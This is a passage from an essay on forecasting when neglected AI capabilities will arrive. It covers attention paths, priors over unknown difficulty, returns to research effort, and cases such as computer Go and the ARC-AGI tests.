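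Myers also compared winners with losers whose equally good proposals had a lower chance of funding because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more, and their papers were closer to the subject the NIH had asked for. Both effects faded after four to five years. Temporary special funding therefore increases research on a subject for a few years, but few researchers may keep working on it after the funding ends. On the other hand, targeted grants seem to attract more productive scientists, and Myers thinks this benefit may outweigh the extra cost.

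Changing field can also damage a career. Studies of established scientists have found a "pivot penalty", usually explained by the loss of expertise, contacts and reputation. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found a penalty even among applicants to doctoral programmes, who have little of these to lose. Those admitted to a new field were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work. A letter of recommendation from someone who publishes in the new field appeared to remove about three-quarters of the disadvantage at admission. Few people publish on a neglected topic, so few can write such letters, and this may limit the number of newcomers.

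Researchers also benefit from staying with a topic. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* associates a one-standard-deviation increase in specialisation with about 25% more citations per paper, though the benefit is smaller for experienced researchers. Even so, *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* found that switching had become more common among physicists over the years. Frequent switching was associated with low productivity early in a career but high productivity later. Established researchers may therefore be best able to switch.

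Changing subject is probably easier in AI than in biology. A biologist who does so may need new equipment, new animals and years of training, while many AI researchers can apply the same methods and computers to new tasks. Companies can also assign staff to a project, or start AI agents on it, within days. But the distance between topics should still matter, so the first people to work on contract drafting will come from research on legal texts, long documents and code, not from robotics. A forecaster can estimate how fast attention could grow by counting the people working on these neighbouring topics.

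### Writing attention paths

A single projected line is misleading because attention may either follow its trend or break from it. It is better to write two or three attention paths, each with the effort for every year and an overall probability.

The earlier estimates for contract drafting came to about $440 million a year, with $240 million in public research and $200 million at five companies. On the continuation path, this total grows at the declining rate calculated above. On the surge path, it matches the continuation path for two years, doubles in both the third and fourth years, and then grows by 9%. On the stagnation path, it stays at $440 million because companies prefer other projects.

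A forecaster can take starting probabilities from a comparison group. Suppose 60 topics were of similar size and growth some years ago (the numbers here are invented). Within five years, 9 had surged, 12 had stagnated and 39 had continued roughly on trend, which gives 15%, 20% and 65%. Suppose also that a large company has just released a benchmark for contracts, and that such releases were twice as common before surges as in the other cases. The forecaster doubles the weight of the surges from 9 to 18 and divides each number by the new total of 69, which gives about 26%, 17% and 57%.

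| Path | Probability | Effort in year 5 | Total over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | 57% | $830 million | $3.4 billion |
| Surge | 26% | $2.7 billion | $7.4 billion |
| Stagnation | 17% | $440 million | $2.2 billion |

The forecaster should then check that the surge is possible. If companies supplied three-quarters of the final level of spending, they would spend $2 billion a year on contract drafting. That is about 7% of the five companies' current research budgets of $6 billion each, or 3% if the budgets double. They spend 0.7% now, so this would be a major change of priorities, but customer demand could plausibly cause it. The remaining $660 million would pay for about 4,400 researcher-years of public work, up from 1,600. If only 5,000 people work in the neighbouring topics, more than half of them would have to move to contract drafting. In that case, given what Myers found,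 the forecaster should assume a slower surge or a larger contribution from companies.

The forecaster should keep the paths separate until each has its own arrival date, and can then average over those dates. Averaging the paths themselves gives an effort of about $1.2 billion in year 5, but none of the paths comes near that figure, and more than half of it comes from a surge that probably won't happen.

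For each path, the forecaster should also list signs that would confirm it within about a year. A surge in research on contract drafting should first appear as advertisements for lawyers at AI companies, purchases of legal training environments, and several companies reporting results on the same contract benchmark. Papers would follow. If none of these signs has appeared after a year, the forecaster should lower the probability of a surge, even if the number of papers is still rising at its usual rate.

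## Turning an effort estimate into an arrival date

To turn an attention path into an arrival date, a forecaster also needs to know how much work the capability requires. For a neglected capability, nobody may know this even to within a factor of ten. One solution is to spread probability over a wide range of possible amounts of work, remove the amounts that past failure has ruled out, and convert the rest into years.

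### A problem of unknown difficulty

In a 2014 essay for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out a simple way to turn an effort estimate into an arrival date for problems such as building an economical fusion reactor. He assumes that each problem has a fixed difficulty $D$ and that researchers solve it when their total effort reaches $D$. In reality luck also matters, but he thinks that allowing for it would change expectations only slightly.

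The method suits one-off problems whose difficulty is uncertain by orders of magnitude. As a rough test, Cotton-Barratt suggests that no tenfold range of difficulty should have more than a 30% chance of containing the true value. Proofreading a book fails this test, because we know roughly how long a page takes and can multiply by the number of pages.

For problems that pass, a forecaster can use a log-uniform prior, the assumption that each doubling of required effort is equally likely to be the one in which researchers solve the problem. Going from 10 to 20 researcher-years then has the same chance of success as going from 10,000 to 20,000. The range must have two ends, because otherwise the probabilities would add up to more than 100%. If $x$ is the smallest amount of effort that could plausibly be enough and $U$ is the largest, the chance that researchers succeed by the time their total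 effort reaches $E$ is

$$P(D \le E) = \frac{\ln(E/x)}{\ln(U/x)}$$

Suppose that a capability looked, before anyone started, as if it might take anything from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years. That range contains four factors of ten with a 25% chance each. Researchers have since spent 1,000 researcher-years without success, which rules out the lower half of the range. The forecaster removes that half and scales up the rest so that it adds up to 100% again. If $S$ is the stock of past effort, the result is

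$$P = \frac{\ln(E/x)-\ln(S/x)}{\ln(U/x)-\ln(S/x)} = \frac{\ln(E/S)}{\ln(U/S)}$$

The lower end $x$ cancels out, so a bad guess about it no longer matters. The upper bound remains in the formula.

The chance reaches 50% when $E = \sqrt{SU}$. With a stock of 1,000 researcher-years and an upper bound of 100,000, this median is 10,000. Researchers have already done 1,000, so 9,000 remain until the median.

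### From effort to years

At 200 researcher-years a year, the remaining 9,000 take 45 years. At 1,000 a year they take 9. If the flow starts at 200 and grows smoothly by 30% a year, the time $t$ to an even chance satisfies

$$\frac{200\,(1.3^{t}-1)}{\ln 1.3} = 9{,}000$$

which gives 9.7 years. A small field that grows quickly can therefore reach an even chance almost as soon as one that was five times as large from the start.

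These figures assume that five times as many people make five times as much progress. In practice, doubling the researchers on a problem usually less than doubles the progress per year, because some repeat each other's work and others have to wait for a colleague's result. This loss is called the parallelisation penalty. If progress is proportional to the square root of the number of researchers, a team of 1,000 achieves only about 2.2 times as much per year as a team of 200, and needs 20 years instead of 9.

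| Yearly effort | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 10 years | Years to an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 15% | 24% | 45 |
| 1,000 | 39% | 52% | 9 |
| 200, growing 30% a year | 24% | 52% | 9.7 |
| 1,000, with progress by the square root of staff | 26% | 37% | 20 |

The growing field and the steady field of 1,000 have almost the same median but quite different chances of success in the first five years, so a forecaster should report more than the median. If the effort counted here covers only the research, the result is a feasibility date rather than an arrival date.

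### The chance of success now

The same formula gives the chance of success at the present rate of work. One more researcher-year adds $1/(S\ln(U/S))$ to the probability, as Cotton-Barratt also found, so with a yearly flow $f$ the yearly chance is

$$p = \frac{f/S}{\ln(U/S)}$$

Take a well-studied capability with a stock of 10,000 researcher-years, a flow of 1,000 and an upper bound of 100,000. Its yearly chance is 4.3%. A neglected capability with the same upper bound, a stock of 1,000 and a flow of 100 has a yearly chance of 2.2%. A tenfold shortage of effort has only halved the chance. (Over a whole year the figures are slightly lower, 4.1% and 2.1%, because each researcher-year counts for less as the stock grows.)

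The formula combines the two opposite inferences from neglect, since a smaller $f$ lowers the chance and a smaller $S$ raises it. In this example the two effects cancel because the flow is 10% of the stock in both cases. The remaining difference arises because the neglected capability has two factors of ten left to search before the upper bound, while the well-studied one has one.

The result therefore assumes that the neglected capability's stock and flow are smaller by the same factor. If researchers have abandoned a well-studied problem, leaving a stock of 10,000 researcher-years but a flow of only 100 a year, the yearly chance falls tenfold to 0.4%. If a long-neglected capability suddenly gets 1,000 researcher-years a year, its stock doubles in a year and its chance of success that year is 15%. The result also assumes that both capabilities have the same maximum difficulty. If researchers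 avoided one because it looked harder, its upper bound might be a million researcher-years, which would reduce the 2.2% to 1.4%.

Neglect delays the median arrival date much more than it reduces the yearly chance of arrival. If yearly research effort stays constant, the well-studied capability takes 22 years to reach a 50% chance of having arrived, and the neglected one takes 90. Both add 10% of their original stock of effort each year, but the well-studied capability needs 3.2 times its original stock to reach that chance, while the neglected one needs 10 times.

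### Semi-informative priors

Another method replaces the upper bound with a judgement about how likely early attempts were to succeed. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asks what someone should believe about AGI after learning only how much work researchers have done each year since 1956 and that they have not yet succeeded. He divides the work into trials that all have the same unknown chance of success.

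He starts with Laplace's rule of succession, under which the chance of success on the next trial after $n$ failures is $1/(n+2)$. If each calendar year is a trial, the 64 failures up to 2020 give AGI a 1 in 66 chance of arriving in the next year and a 20% chance of arriving by 2036. But the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten, which is absurd for such an ambitious project.

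Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the chance of success on the first trial, $1/N$. A further setting controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. With his preferred value for it, the chance of success within the next $m$ trials is

$$P = \frac{m}{N+n+m-1}$$

Laplace's rule is the case where $N = 2$. Davidson compares AGI with other ambitious technologies, with inventions that transformed society and with mathematical conjectures, and favours an $N$ between 100 and 1,000. His central value of 300 gives a probability of 16/379, or 4.2%, that AGI arrives by 2036. He considers all these comparisons fairly weak, and $N$ affects the answer more than any other input.

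Counting calendar years ignores how many people are working. Davidson's alternative is to count each 1% increase in total researcher-years as a trial, so that the number of trials in a year is

$$m = \frac{\ln(1+f/S)}{\ln 1.01}$$

With a stock of 1,000, a flow of 100 gives about 10 trials in the coming year, and a flow of 1,000 gives 70. Davidson set the chance per trial so that a field growing by 4.3% a year, the average for US research, would get the same forecast as before. He estimated that AI research was growing by about 11% a year. That means roughly two and a half times as many trials, and his central estimate for 2036 rose from 4% to 8%. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains that a forecaster can extend the method to any later year by multiplying the chances of failure in each year until then.

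In a comment on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, the LessWrong version of that explanation, a reader objects that research has no clear first trial, so the probability of success on that trial is meaningless. Davidson's approach partly avoids this problem because a forecaster can start from a judgement about a longer period, such as a 10% chance in the first 20 years, and work out $N$ from that. Dividing the years into months then changes the number of trials and the chance per trial, but hardly changes the forecast. The forecaster still needs a basis for the 20-year judgement, though, and there may be few good comparisons for a new capability.

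Cotton-Barratt discusses a third distribution, the Pareto, which also has no upper bound. After a stock $S$ of failed effort, each further researcher-year has a chance of $\alpha/S$, where $\alpha$ depends on how likely extreme difficulties are. When LessWrong published his essay as *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, a reader doubted that real problems follow this pattern and asked for examples. But the Pareto is useful for checking how much the earlier comparison depends on the log-uniform prior:

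| Prior | Yearly chance with stock 10,000, flow 1,000 | Yearly chance with stock 1,000, flow 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform, upper bound 100,000 | 4.3% | 2.2% |
| Pareto, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Semi-informative, $N = 300$ | 0.8% | 1.0% |

The last row counts trials from the first researcher-year. I didn't base any of these settings on data, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

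The shortage of effort halves the chance of arrival under the log-uniform prior, makes no difference under the Pareto prior, and slightly raises the chance under the semi-informative prior, because the neglected capability has fewer past failures counted against it. The chance doesn't fall by anything close to a factor of ten under any of the three.

Davidson advises against using his method when success is very likely by some end point. Suppose AGI needs at least $10^{20}$ computing operations, and there is a 90% chance that $10^{40}$ is enough. If each factor of ten counts as a trial, his formula gives more than a 50% chance of AGI by $10^{23}$ operations, which is near the bottom of the range. He recommends a log-uniform prior for such cases.

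### The research production function

Both methods treat equal percentage increases in effort as comparable steps. Growth economics offers a reason for this in its research production function, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) writes in essentially this form:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = a\,L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, $\dot A/A$ is its growth rate, $L$ is the number of researchers and $a$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ sets the parallelisation penalty. At $\lambda = 1$ there is no penalty, and at $\lambda = 0.5$ progress is proportional to the square root of the number of researchers. The exponent $\beta$ measures how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. If $\beta$ is zero, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at the same rate, but if $\beta$ is positive, growth slows unless the number of researchers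 keeps rising. If that number grows at a rate $g_L$, the growth rate of technology settles at $\lambda g_L/\beta$.

Without a parallelisation penalty, solving the equation gives

$$A \propto E^{1/\beta}$$

where $E$ is again total effort. Every 1% increase in total effort therefore raises technology by the same percentage. Davidson then assumes that each 1% rise in technology is equally likely to produce the capability, and it follows that each 1% rise in effort is too. That assumption is open to question. If each absolute gain were equally likely to succeed instead, later percentage increases in effort would be worth more than early ones.

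Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use a similar relation for AI software, in which every doubling of total research produces a fixed number of doublings in performance. They note that the cost of solar panels and transistors has followed a similar pattern, falling as total production has grown. But they say that most of the support is indirect and that another relation might fit better.

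With a penalty, the forecaster has to add up $L^{\lambda}$ for each year instead of $L$, which changes the stock as well as the flow. Suppose the stock of 1,000 researcher-years came from 100 people working for ten years. Under the square-root rule, each of their researcher-years counts as much as 1.4 from a team of 200, so the corrected stock is about 1,400. This raises the time to an even chance for the team of 1,000 from 20 years to 23. The size of the penalty affects the result more than this correction does. With the original stock and $\lambda = 0.75$, the value that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes, the team would need about 13 years.

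There is good reason to include some penalty, since *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) cites a combined analysis of earlier studies that found fairly strong diminishing returns to research inputs. Eth and Davidson expect a smaller penalty when AI systems do the research, because copies of a system can share information more easily than people can. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, notes that $\lambda$ is harder to estimate from data on past research than its ratio to $\beta$. The ratio is enough to project steady growth, but predicting whether a sudden fivefold increase in staff would help requires $\lambda$ itself.

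Researchers are also only part of the effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) measures growth in research effort as an average, weighted by spending, of the growth in staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI systems that do research. If staff take half the budget and grow by 10% a year, while computing power takes the other half and grows by 60%, effort grows by 35%. Growth in spending can differ from this figure because it also includes price changes. If chips have become cheaper, a million dollars buys more experiments now than it did five years ago, so a stock measured in dollars overstates past work.

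### Using measured progress

Many capabilities consist of smaller problems, so a forecast can use partial success as evidence, not only the fact that researchers have not yet succeeded. In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt considers a field with about the same number of problems at each order of magnitude of difficulty. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, they solve roughly the same number with each doubling of total effort. This pattern does not hold near the beginning or end of a field, or when one discovery matters far more than the rest.

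Suppose an AI system can draft 30 of 100 common types of contract after 1,000 researcher-years of work, and each doubling of effort has added 10 types. Reaching 50 types would take two more doublings, or 3,000 more researcher-years. At 200 researcher-years per year, that would take 15 years. Although this estimate needs no upper bound, it requires several years of comparable test results, which are often unavailable for a neglected capability.

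The choice of model can move a forecast date by years, even when there is a good trend to extend, as there is in programming. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) starts from METR's measurements of how long a programming task AI systems can complete, and extends the trend to the point where they could replace a company's whole coding staff. It then adjusts for changes in computing power, labour and the help AI gives researchers. The December 2025 version put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous version did, mainly because its makers had changed how they modelled AI's help, not because of new data.

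### Averaging over attention paths

Suppose a capability has a stock of 1,000 researcher-years and an upper bound of 100,000, and there are two equally likely attention paths. On one, effort stays at 200 a year. On the other, it rises to 2,000 after the third year. After ten years, total effort is 3,000 on the steady path and 15,600 on the rising one:

$$\frac{\ln 3}{\ln 100} = 24\%, \qquad \frac{\ln 15.6}{\ln 100} = 60\%$$

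The average of the two chances is 42%. A forecaster who averages the effort first gets a total of 9,300 researcher-years and a chance of 48%, which is too high. Averaging the effort in effect moves some of it from the path with a lot to the path with little, where it raises the chance more.

Averaging the two paths' medians is also misleading. The steady path reaches a 50% chance after 45 years and the rising path after about 7, which average to 26 years. But the combined chance reaches 50% after only 15 years, because the rising path contributes most of the early probability.

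The error is small when the paths are similar. For contract drafting, the three paths had five-year totals of $3.4 billion, $7.4 billion and $2.2 billion. If spending had always grown by 25% a year, the stock would be five times the present $440 million, or $2.2 billion. With an invented upper bound of $220 billion and no parallelisation penalty, the chances of success within five years are:

| Path | Probability of the path | Chance of success on it |
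|---|---|---|
| Continuation | 57% | 20% |
| Surge | 26% | 32% |
| Stagnation | 17% | 15% |

The weighted average is 22%, and averaging the spending first gives 23%. Any spillover effort would raise the chance on all three paths.

This calculation assumes that difficulty is unrelated to the path effort takes, but researchers often join a field because it has just made progress. Davidson acknowledges that his method ignores this. In the two-path example, if effort would rise only after a striking result, the chance on the rising path might be 75% instead of 60%, and the average would be 49%. A forecaster who expects a prize or a new customer to cause the rise has less reason to raise the chance this way.

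### Unknown upper bounds

An upper bound for a neglected capability is usually little more than a guess. With a stock of 1,000 and a flow of 200, changing it has these effects:

| Upper bound | Chance within a year | Chance within 10 years | Years to an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8% | 48% | 11 |
| 100,000 | 4% | 24% | 45 |
| 1,000,000 | 3% | 16% | 153 |

Raising the bound a hundredfold divides the chance of success within ten years by three but multiplies the median wait by 14. The log-uniform model is therefore much better for estimating the chance of success in the next decade than for predicting the year when success becomes more likely than not.

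Sometimes a slow but reliable method sets an upper bound on the effort needed. For contracts, that method might be having lawyers write and check training examples for every common situation. Cotton-Barratt notes that the probability distribution should then have a spike at the amount of effort this method takes, since researchers who find nothing quicker can always use it.

Without such a method, a forecaster can weight several bounds. The weights should change with the evidence, as Davidson shows for competing priors. Suppose the three bounds in the table were equally likely at the start, when the least effort that could be enough was 10 researcher-years. The probability of failure over the first 1,000 researcher-years would have been 33% under the lowest bound, 50% under the middle one and 60% under the highest. Updating on that failure changes the weights to 23%, 35% and 42%, which makes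 the ten-year chance 26%, compared with 29% if the weights stayed equal.

The problem may also have no solution. If the initial probability of this was 10%, and the upper bound is 100,000 if a solution exists, the failure so far raises the probability that there is no solution to 18%. The chance of finding a solution within ten years then falls from 24% to 20%.

Forecasters may also be able to tell that success isn't close. Davidson concedes that his method overestimates the probability of success in the next few years, because it ignores how far present systems are from the goal. A simple correction is to replace the stock in the formula with the smallest total effort that could now be enough to succeed. If experts agree that this minimum is 2,000 researcher-years, the ten-year chance falls from 24% to 10%.

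### Problems that wait for another invention

A capability may depend on an invention that other people are working on, such as a cheaper kind of memory for AI systems. If researchers can work on both at the same time and their difficulties are unrelated, the forecaster multiplies the two probabilities. With a 50% chance that the other invention arrives within ten years, the steady path's 24% chance falls to 12%. Moving more researchers to the capability can't raise the chance above 50%, so the forecaster also needs to estimate attention to the other invention.

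Using Laplace's rule, Davidson finds a 20% chance of AGI by 2036 if one part is still missing, 4% if two independent parts are missing and 0.8% if three are. The 4% and 0.8% figures are probably too low for most real cases, because parts are rarely independent. A better training method, for example, might provide two missing parts at once.

If useful work can't begin until the other invention exists, past failure is weak evidence of how hard the capability is. A thousand researcher-years spent without the right tools may not have ruled out even the easy solutions. In one alternative, Davidson accounts for this by counting from 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, instead of from 1956. With trials counted in researcher-years, this raises his high estimate for 2036 from 15% to 25%. For a neglected capability, the forecaster should likewise include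 in the stock only past work that used tools similar to today's.

### Minimum team sizes

When $\lambda$ is below 1, the research production function implies that output per person rises as a team shrinks and is highest for a researcher working alone. This can't be right for work that needs an expensive training run or several kinds of expert. Fifty academics who each have a few chips may never produce what one team of fifty could with a shared budget.

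A forecaster can allow for this by counting only the effort of teams large enough to succeed. If only 300 of the 1,000 past researcher-years and 60 of the present 200 a year come from such teams, then with an upper bound of 100,000, the wait for a 50% chance of arrival rises from 45 years to 86. If one company then assigns 100 people to the problem, the annual effort that counts rises from 60 researcher-years to 160, and the wait falls to 32 years. Under the original count, the same 100 people would raise annual effort by only half, from 200 to 300.

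The minimum team size is hard to know, and it may be falling as AI agents take over more of the work. A forecaster can estimate it from the size and computing budget of the smallest team that has built a similar capability. If no team working on the neglected capability comes close to matching that team, the forecaster should give most weight to scenarios in which a large company enters the field.

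## How strongly progress has responded to research effort

The parallelisation penalty can change an expected arrival date by a decade or more, so a forecaster needs evidence of how much extra research speeds up progress. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much less progress there would have been if the past decade had provided only half as much of any one of five inputs. Respondents expected the greatest loss from a slower fall in the cost of computing and, according to the preprint, the smallest losses from halving researcher effort and progress in algorithms.

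Both versions of the paper show these results only as a chart. For the previous round, AI Impacts, the research project that runs the survey, gives exact median answers to the same five questions in *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). That round had 738 respondents, who each received a random selection of the survey's questions.

| Input | What respondents had to imagine | Median loss of progress, 2022 |
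|---|---|---|
| Researcher effort | 500 researchers where there had been 1,000 | 25% |
| Funding | Half the budget at universities and companies | 35% |
| Training data | Half the effort on larger and more available datasets | 50% |
| Algorithms | Half as much progress, for instance new ideas half as often | 50% |
| Cheaper computing | Costs fall by a factor of 5 instead of 20 | 60% |

In 2022, algorithms ranked well above researcher effort and level with training data. Their low rank in the 2023 preprint is therefore not a stable result, and the 2025 journal version omits it.

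The losses add up to 220%, so they can't be shares of the credit for past progress. The inputs overlap, because funding pays for researchers and computers, and researchers produce the algorithms. The question about algorithms also isn't very useful for judging effort, because it involves halving a result of research instead of the work that went into it.

The computing question described a larger change than the others. If costs fall by a factor of 5 instead of 20, computing ends up four times as expensive, while the effort question only involved halving the number of researchers. The survey used these factors because 5 is about halfway to 20 on a logarithmic scale. Even if all progress had come from cheaper computing, and every halving of its cost had brought the same gain, progress would have fallen by 46%, but the median answer was 60%. Respondents may have believed that some advances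 need a minimum amount of computing power, or they may not have done the arithmetic. Either way, comparing 60% with 25% exaggerates the importance of computing relative to people.

Grace and colleagues themselves had doubts about the 2023 answers. Views on every input varied widely, and far more people than expected answered 0% or 100%, which suggests that some misunderstood the question. An answer of 100% means that half as many researchers would have made no progress in ten years. Grace and colleagues also argued in the preprint that the fairly even spread across inputs counts against the common view that cheap computing is the main cause of AI progress. They dropped this argument from the journal version, where they pointed out that the computing question had a different form.

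The survey's shortage of company researchers matters here too. Grace and colleagues compared random samples of respondents and non-respondents and found that people working in industry were only 61% as common among the respondents.

The survey's next round, published in September 2026, may have repeated the question, since earlier rounds kept nearly all of their questions, but neither AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* nor Portfolio's account of that round gives a result. The 2022 medians are therefore the best figures to use, though the respondents answered before ChatGPT existed.

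### What a 25% loss implies

If progress per year is proportional to $L^{\lambda}$, where $L$ is the number of researchers, then the median answer on researcher effort implies

$$0.5^{\lambda} = 0.75, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\ln 0.75}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.42$$

This penalty is slightly larger than the square-root rule's. With this value, five times as many researchers make progress only about twice as fast. In the earlier example of a capability with a stock of 1,000 researcher-years, going from 200 researchers to 1,000 would cut the wait for an even chance of arrival from 45 years to about 23, rather than to the 9 years expected if progress were proportional to the number of researchers.

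However, the same answer is consistent with no parallelisation penalty at all. Suppose researchers had done 1,000 researcher-years of work before the decade began and did 9,000 more during it, and that every doubling of total effort brings the same gain. Halving the decade's work would have left a total of 5,500 instead of 10,000. Progress would then have been

$$\frac{\ln 5.5}{\ln 10} = 74\%$$

of what it was, a loss of 26%. In this version, extra researchers are fully productive, but the problems get harder as the easy ones run out.

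The two explanations lead to very different forecasts for a neglected capability. A sudden increase in staff will bring disappointing results if the loss comes from a penalty on large teams, but will help a great deal if the loss comes from a growing stock of past work, because that stock is small for a neglected capability. The survey can't show which explanation is right, because its questions covered AI as a whole and one size of change.

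In 2023, 60% of respondents said that progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it, and 17% said that it had been faster in the first half. Because the number of researchers was rising in those years, this suggests that problems weren't getting harder quickly enough to cancel the growth in effort. But the median respondent had worked in the area for only five years, and people tend to stay in areas that are going well.

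### Estimates from data

Economists estimate returns to research by comparing a measure of progress with a measure of the work behind it. A useful summary is $r$, the number of doublings in performance per doubling of total research effort. It corresponds to the ratio $\lambda/\beta$ in the research production function.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), the model for much of this work, found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over that period, density doubled about 20 times while yearly research effort doubled only about four times, so $r$ was roughly 5. Progress in a technology can therefore respond strongly to added research effort even as each researcher becomes much less productive.

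Tamay Besiroglu applied the same approach to AI in his 2020 thesis, *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?* He compared growth in research effort with the rate of improvement on benchmarks in subfields of machine learning, including computer vision and natural language processing. He too found that progress per researcher was declining. Using separate subfields helps a forecaster because effort and results vary between them. But benchmarks saturate, so the researcher must convert the score into a measure without a ceiling, and the choice of measure affects the estimate.

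Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho reviewed the available methods in *Estimating Idea Production*. The simplest divides the growth rate of performance by the growth rate of effort. It needs very little data, but it assumes that both have grown steadily for a long time. Regression uses year-to-year variation instead, which can in principle separate $\lambda$ from $\beta$. Bayesian methods start from a plausible range for each exponent and use the data to narrow it, often only slightly. The paper's examples include Stockfish, a free chess program with public records of its development. Stockfish's $r$ was about 0.8, far below the figure for transistors.

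For language models, the range is wide even under the simplest method. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The other half of the calculation is the growth of research effort, which is no better known. If total effort grew by somewhere between 20% and 40% a year (an assumption, not a measurement), the results are:

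| Time for the computing needed to halve | $r$ if effort grew 20% a year | $r$ if effort grew 40% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 9.1 | 4.9 |
| 8 months | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| 14 months | 3.3 | 1.8 |

The highest value is five times the lowest, although no input in the table is unreasonable. Growth in computing power adds further error. If larger experiments produced some of the better algorithms, these values overstate how much researchers contributed.

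Eth and Davidson used estimates like these to assess whether $r$ exceeds 1. Once AI systems do the research, each doubling in software performance also in effect doubles the research workforce, so if $r$ is above 1, progress would speed up by itself, even with no new chips. They judged that $r$ could well be that high, but not with confidence. Whether $r$ exceeds 1 matters less for forecasting a single capability. The difference between an $r$ of 0.8 and one of 5 still matters a lot, because $r$ determines how much a doubling of effort raises a system's performance.

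None of these estimates comes from an experiment, and researchers tend to join successful subfields, so effort looks more productive than it is. Researchers also leave problems they have solved, so effort can be lowest on the problems where it has succeeded most.

### People or computing power

The value of extra researchers depends on whether they have the computing power to test their ideas. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. When it is close to zero, researchers and computing power are useful only in fixed proportions, so whichever is scarcer limits progress. When it is well above 1, plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.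 Their method relies on the fall in the price of computing relative to salaries. If companies respond by buying far more computing power per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes.

The basic model gave an elasticity of about 2.6, which means that people can replace computing power fairly easily. A second model assumed that the most informative experiments have to be nearly as large as the leading models, and so have become more expensive. Its estimate was about zero, which means that people can barely replace computing power at all. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether small experiments are good enough. The data cover only four companies over a decade, which is too little to decide between the models.

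Some evidence suggests that scale matters. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested individual improvements in small experiments and found that together they explained only a small part of the measured gains. Much of the rest came from changes that help more as models grow, above all the switch from older networks to the transformer. A team with few chips could have worked on such a change without finding out how much it helps larger models.

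Whether staff or computing power is the better measure of research effort probably varies by capability. Researchers improving how an AI system asks colleagues for missing information could learn a lot from a finished model and a few hundred test conversations. If they think the ability requires a different kind of initial training, however, each attempt may cost millions of dollars. A forecaster should therefore find out what a typical experiment costs before choosing a measure.

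### Computer Go

Go is the standard example of a problem that was solved once a company worked on it seriously. Until 2014, individuals and small groups wrote the best programs. Rémi Coulom wrote Crazy Stone, and a very small team wrote Zen. These programs had improved quickly after 2006, when a new method of searching through possible moves appeared, but professionals could still beat them after giving them a head start of several stones.

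DeepMind then put a large team on the problem. Its paper on AlphaGo, *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), has 20 authors. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5-0 in October 2015, and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4-1 in March 2016. Silver and colleagues rated the programs on the Elo scale, on which a player 200 points ahead wins about three games in four. Crazy Stone scored 1,929. AlphaGo scored 2,890 on a single machine and 3,140 with about 20 times as much hardware.

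In his 2016 essay *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argued that AlphaGo was less of a break from the earlier trend than it appeared, because DeepMind had used much more hardware and many more people than previous teams. Anyone who extends a trend in Go programs without considering hardware and staff assumes that both will keep growing as before.

The ratings can be used to estimate roughly how much of the jump came from hardware used during play. Increasing hardware twentyfold, or a little over four doublings, added 250 points, which is nearly 60 per doubling. At that rate, closing the 961-point gap between Crazy Stone and the single-machine AlphaGo would take about 17 doublings, or more than a hundred thousand times as much hardware. So most of the gain came from better methods and from training with far more computing power than earlier Go programmers had.

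The main rival explanation is progress in neural networks for recognising images, which had improved greatly since 2012. Go positions look enough like images that the same kind of network can learn to predict an expert's next move. Clark and Storkey at the University of Edinburgh did this in 2014, and Facebook had a Go program based on such a network by late 2015. Someone would therefore probably have beaten the top players within a few years even without DeepMind, so the extra effort may have brought the date forward by only that much.

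The case also shows that a concentrated effort can produce a narrow result. The expert survey lists the different task of beating the best Go players after practising on only as many games as they have played. According to Grace and colleagues, Lee Sedol had probably played 50,000 games, while AlphaGo had played perhaps a hundred million against itself. A forecaster who had defined the capability as learning Go from a human amount of practice would have had to treat DeepMind's project as largely irrelevant.

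### The ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet introduced the test now called ARC-AGI-1 in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles easy. Chollet designed them so that memorised knowledge would help little.

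In a June 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Chollet said that OpenAI had set back progress towards artificial general intelligence by perhaps five to ten years. His reasons were that leading companies had stopped publishing their research and that the success of language models had drawn people and money away from every other approach. His claim implies that the other approaches would have made good progress with more attention.

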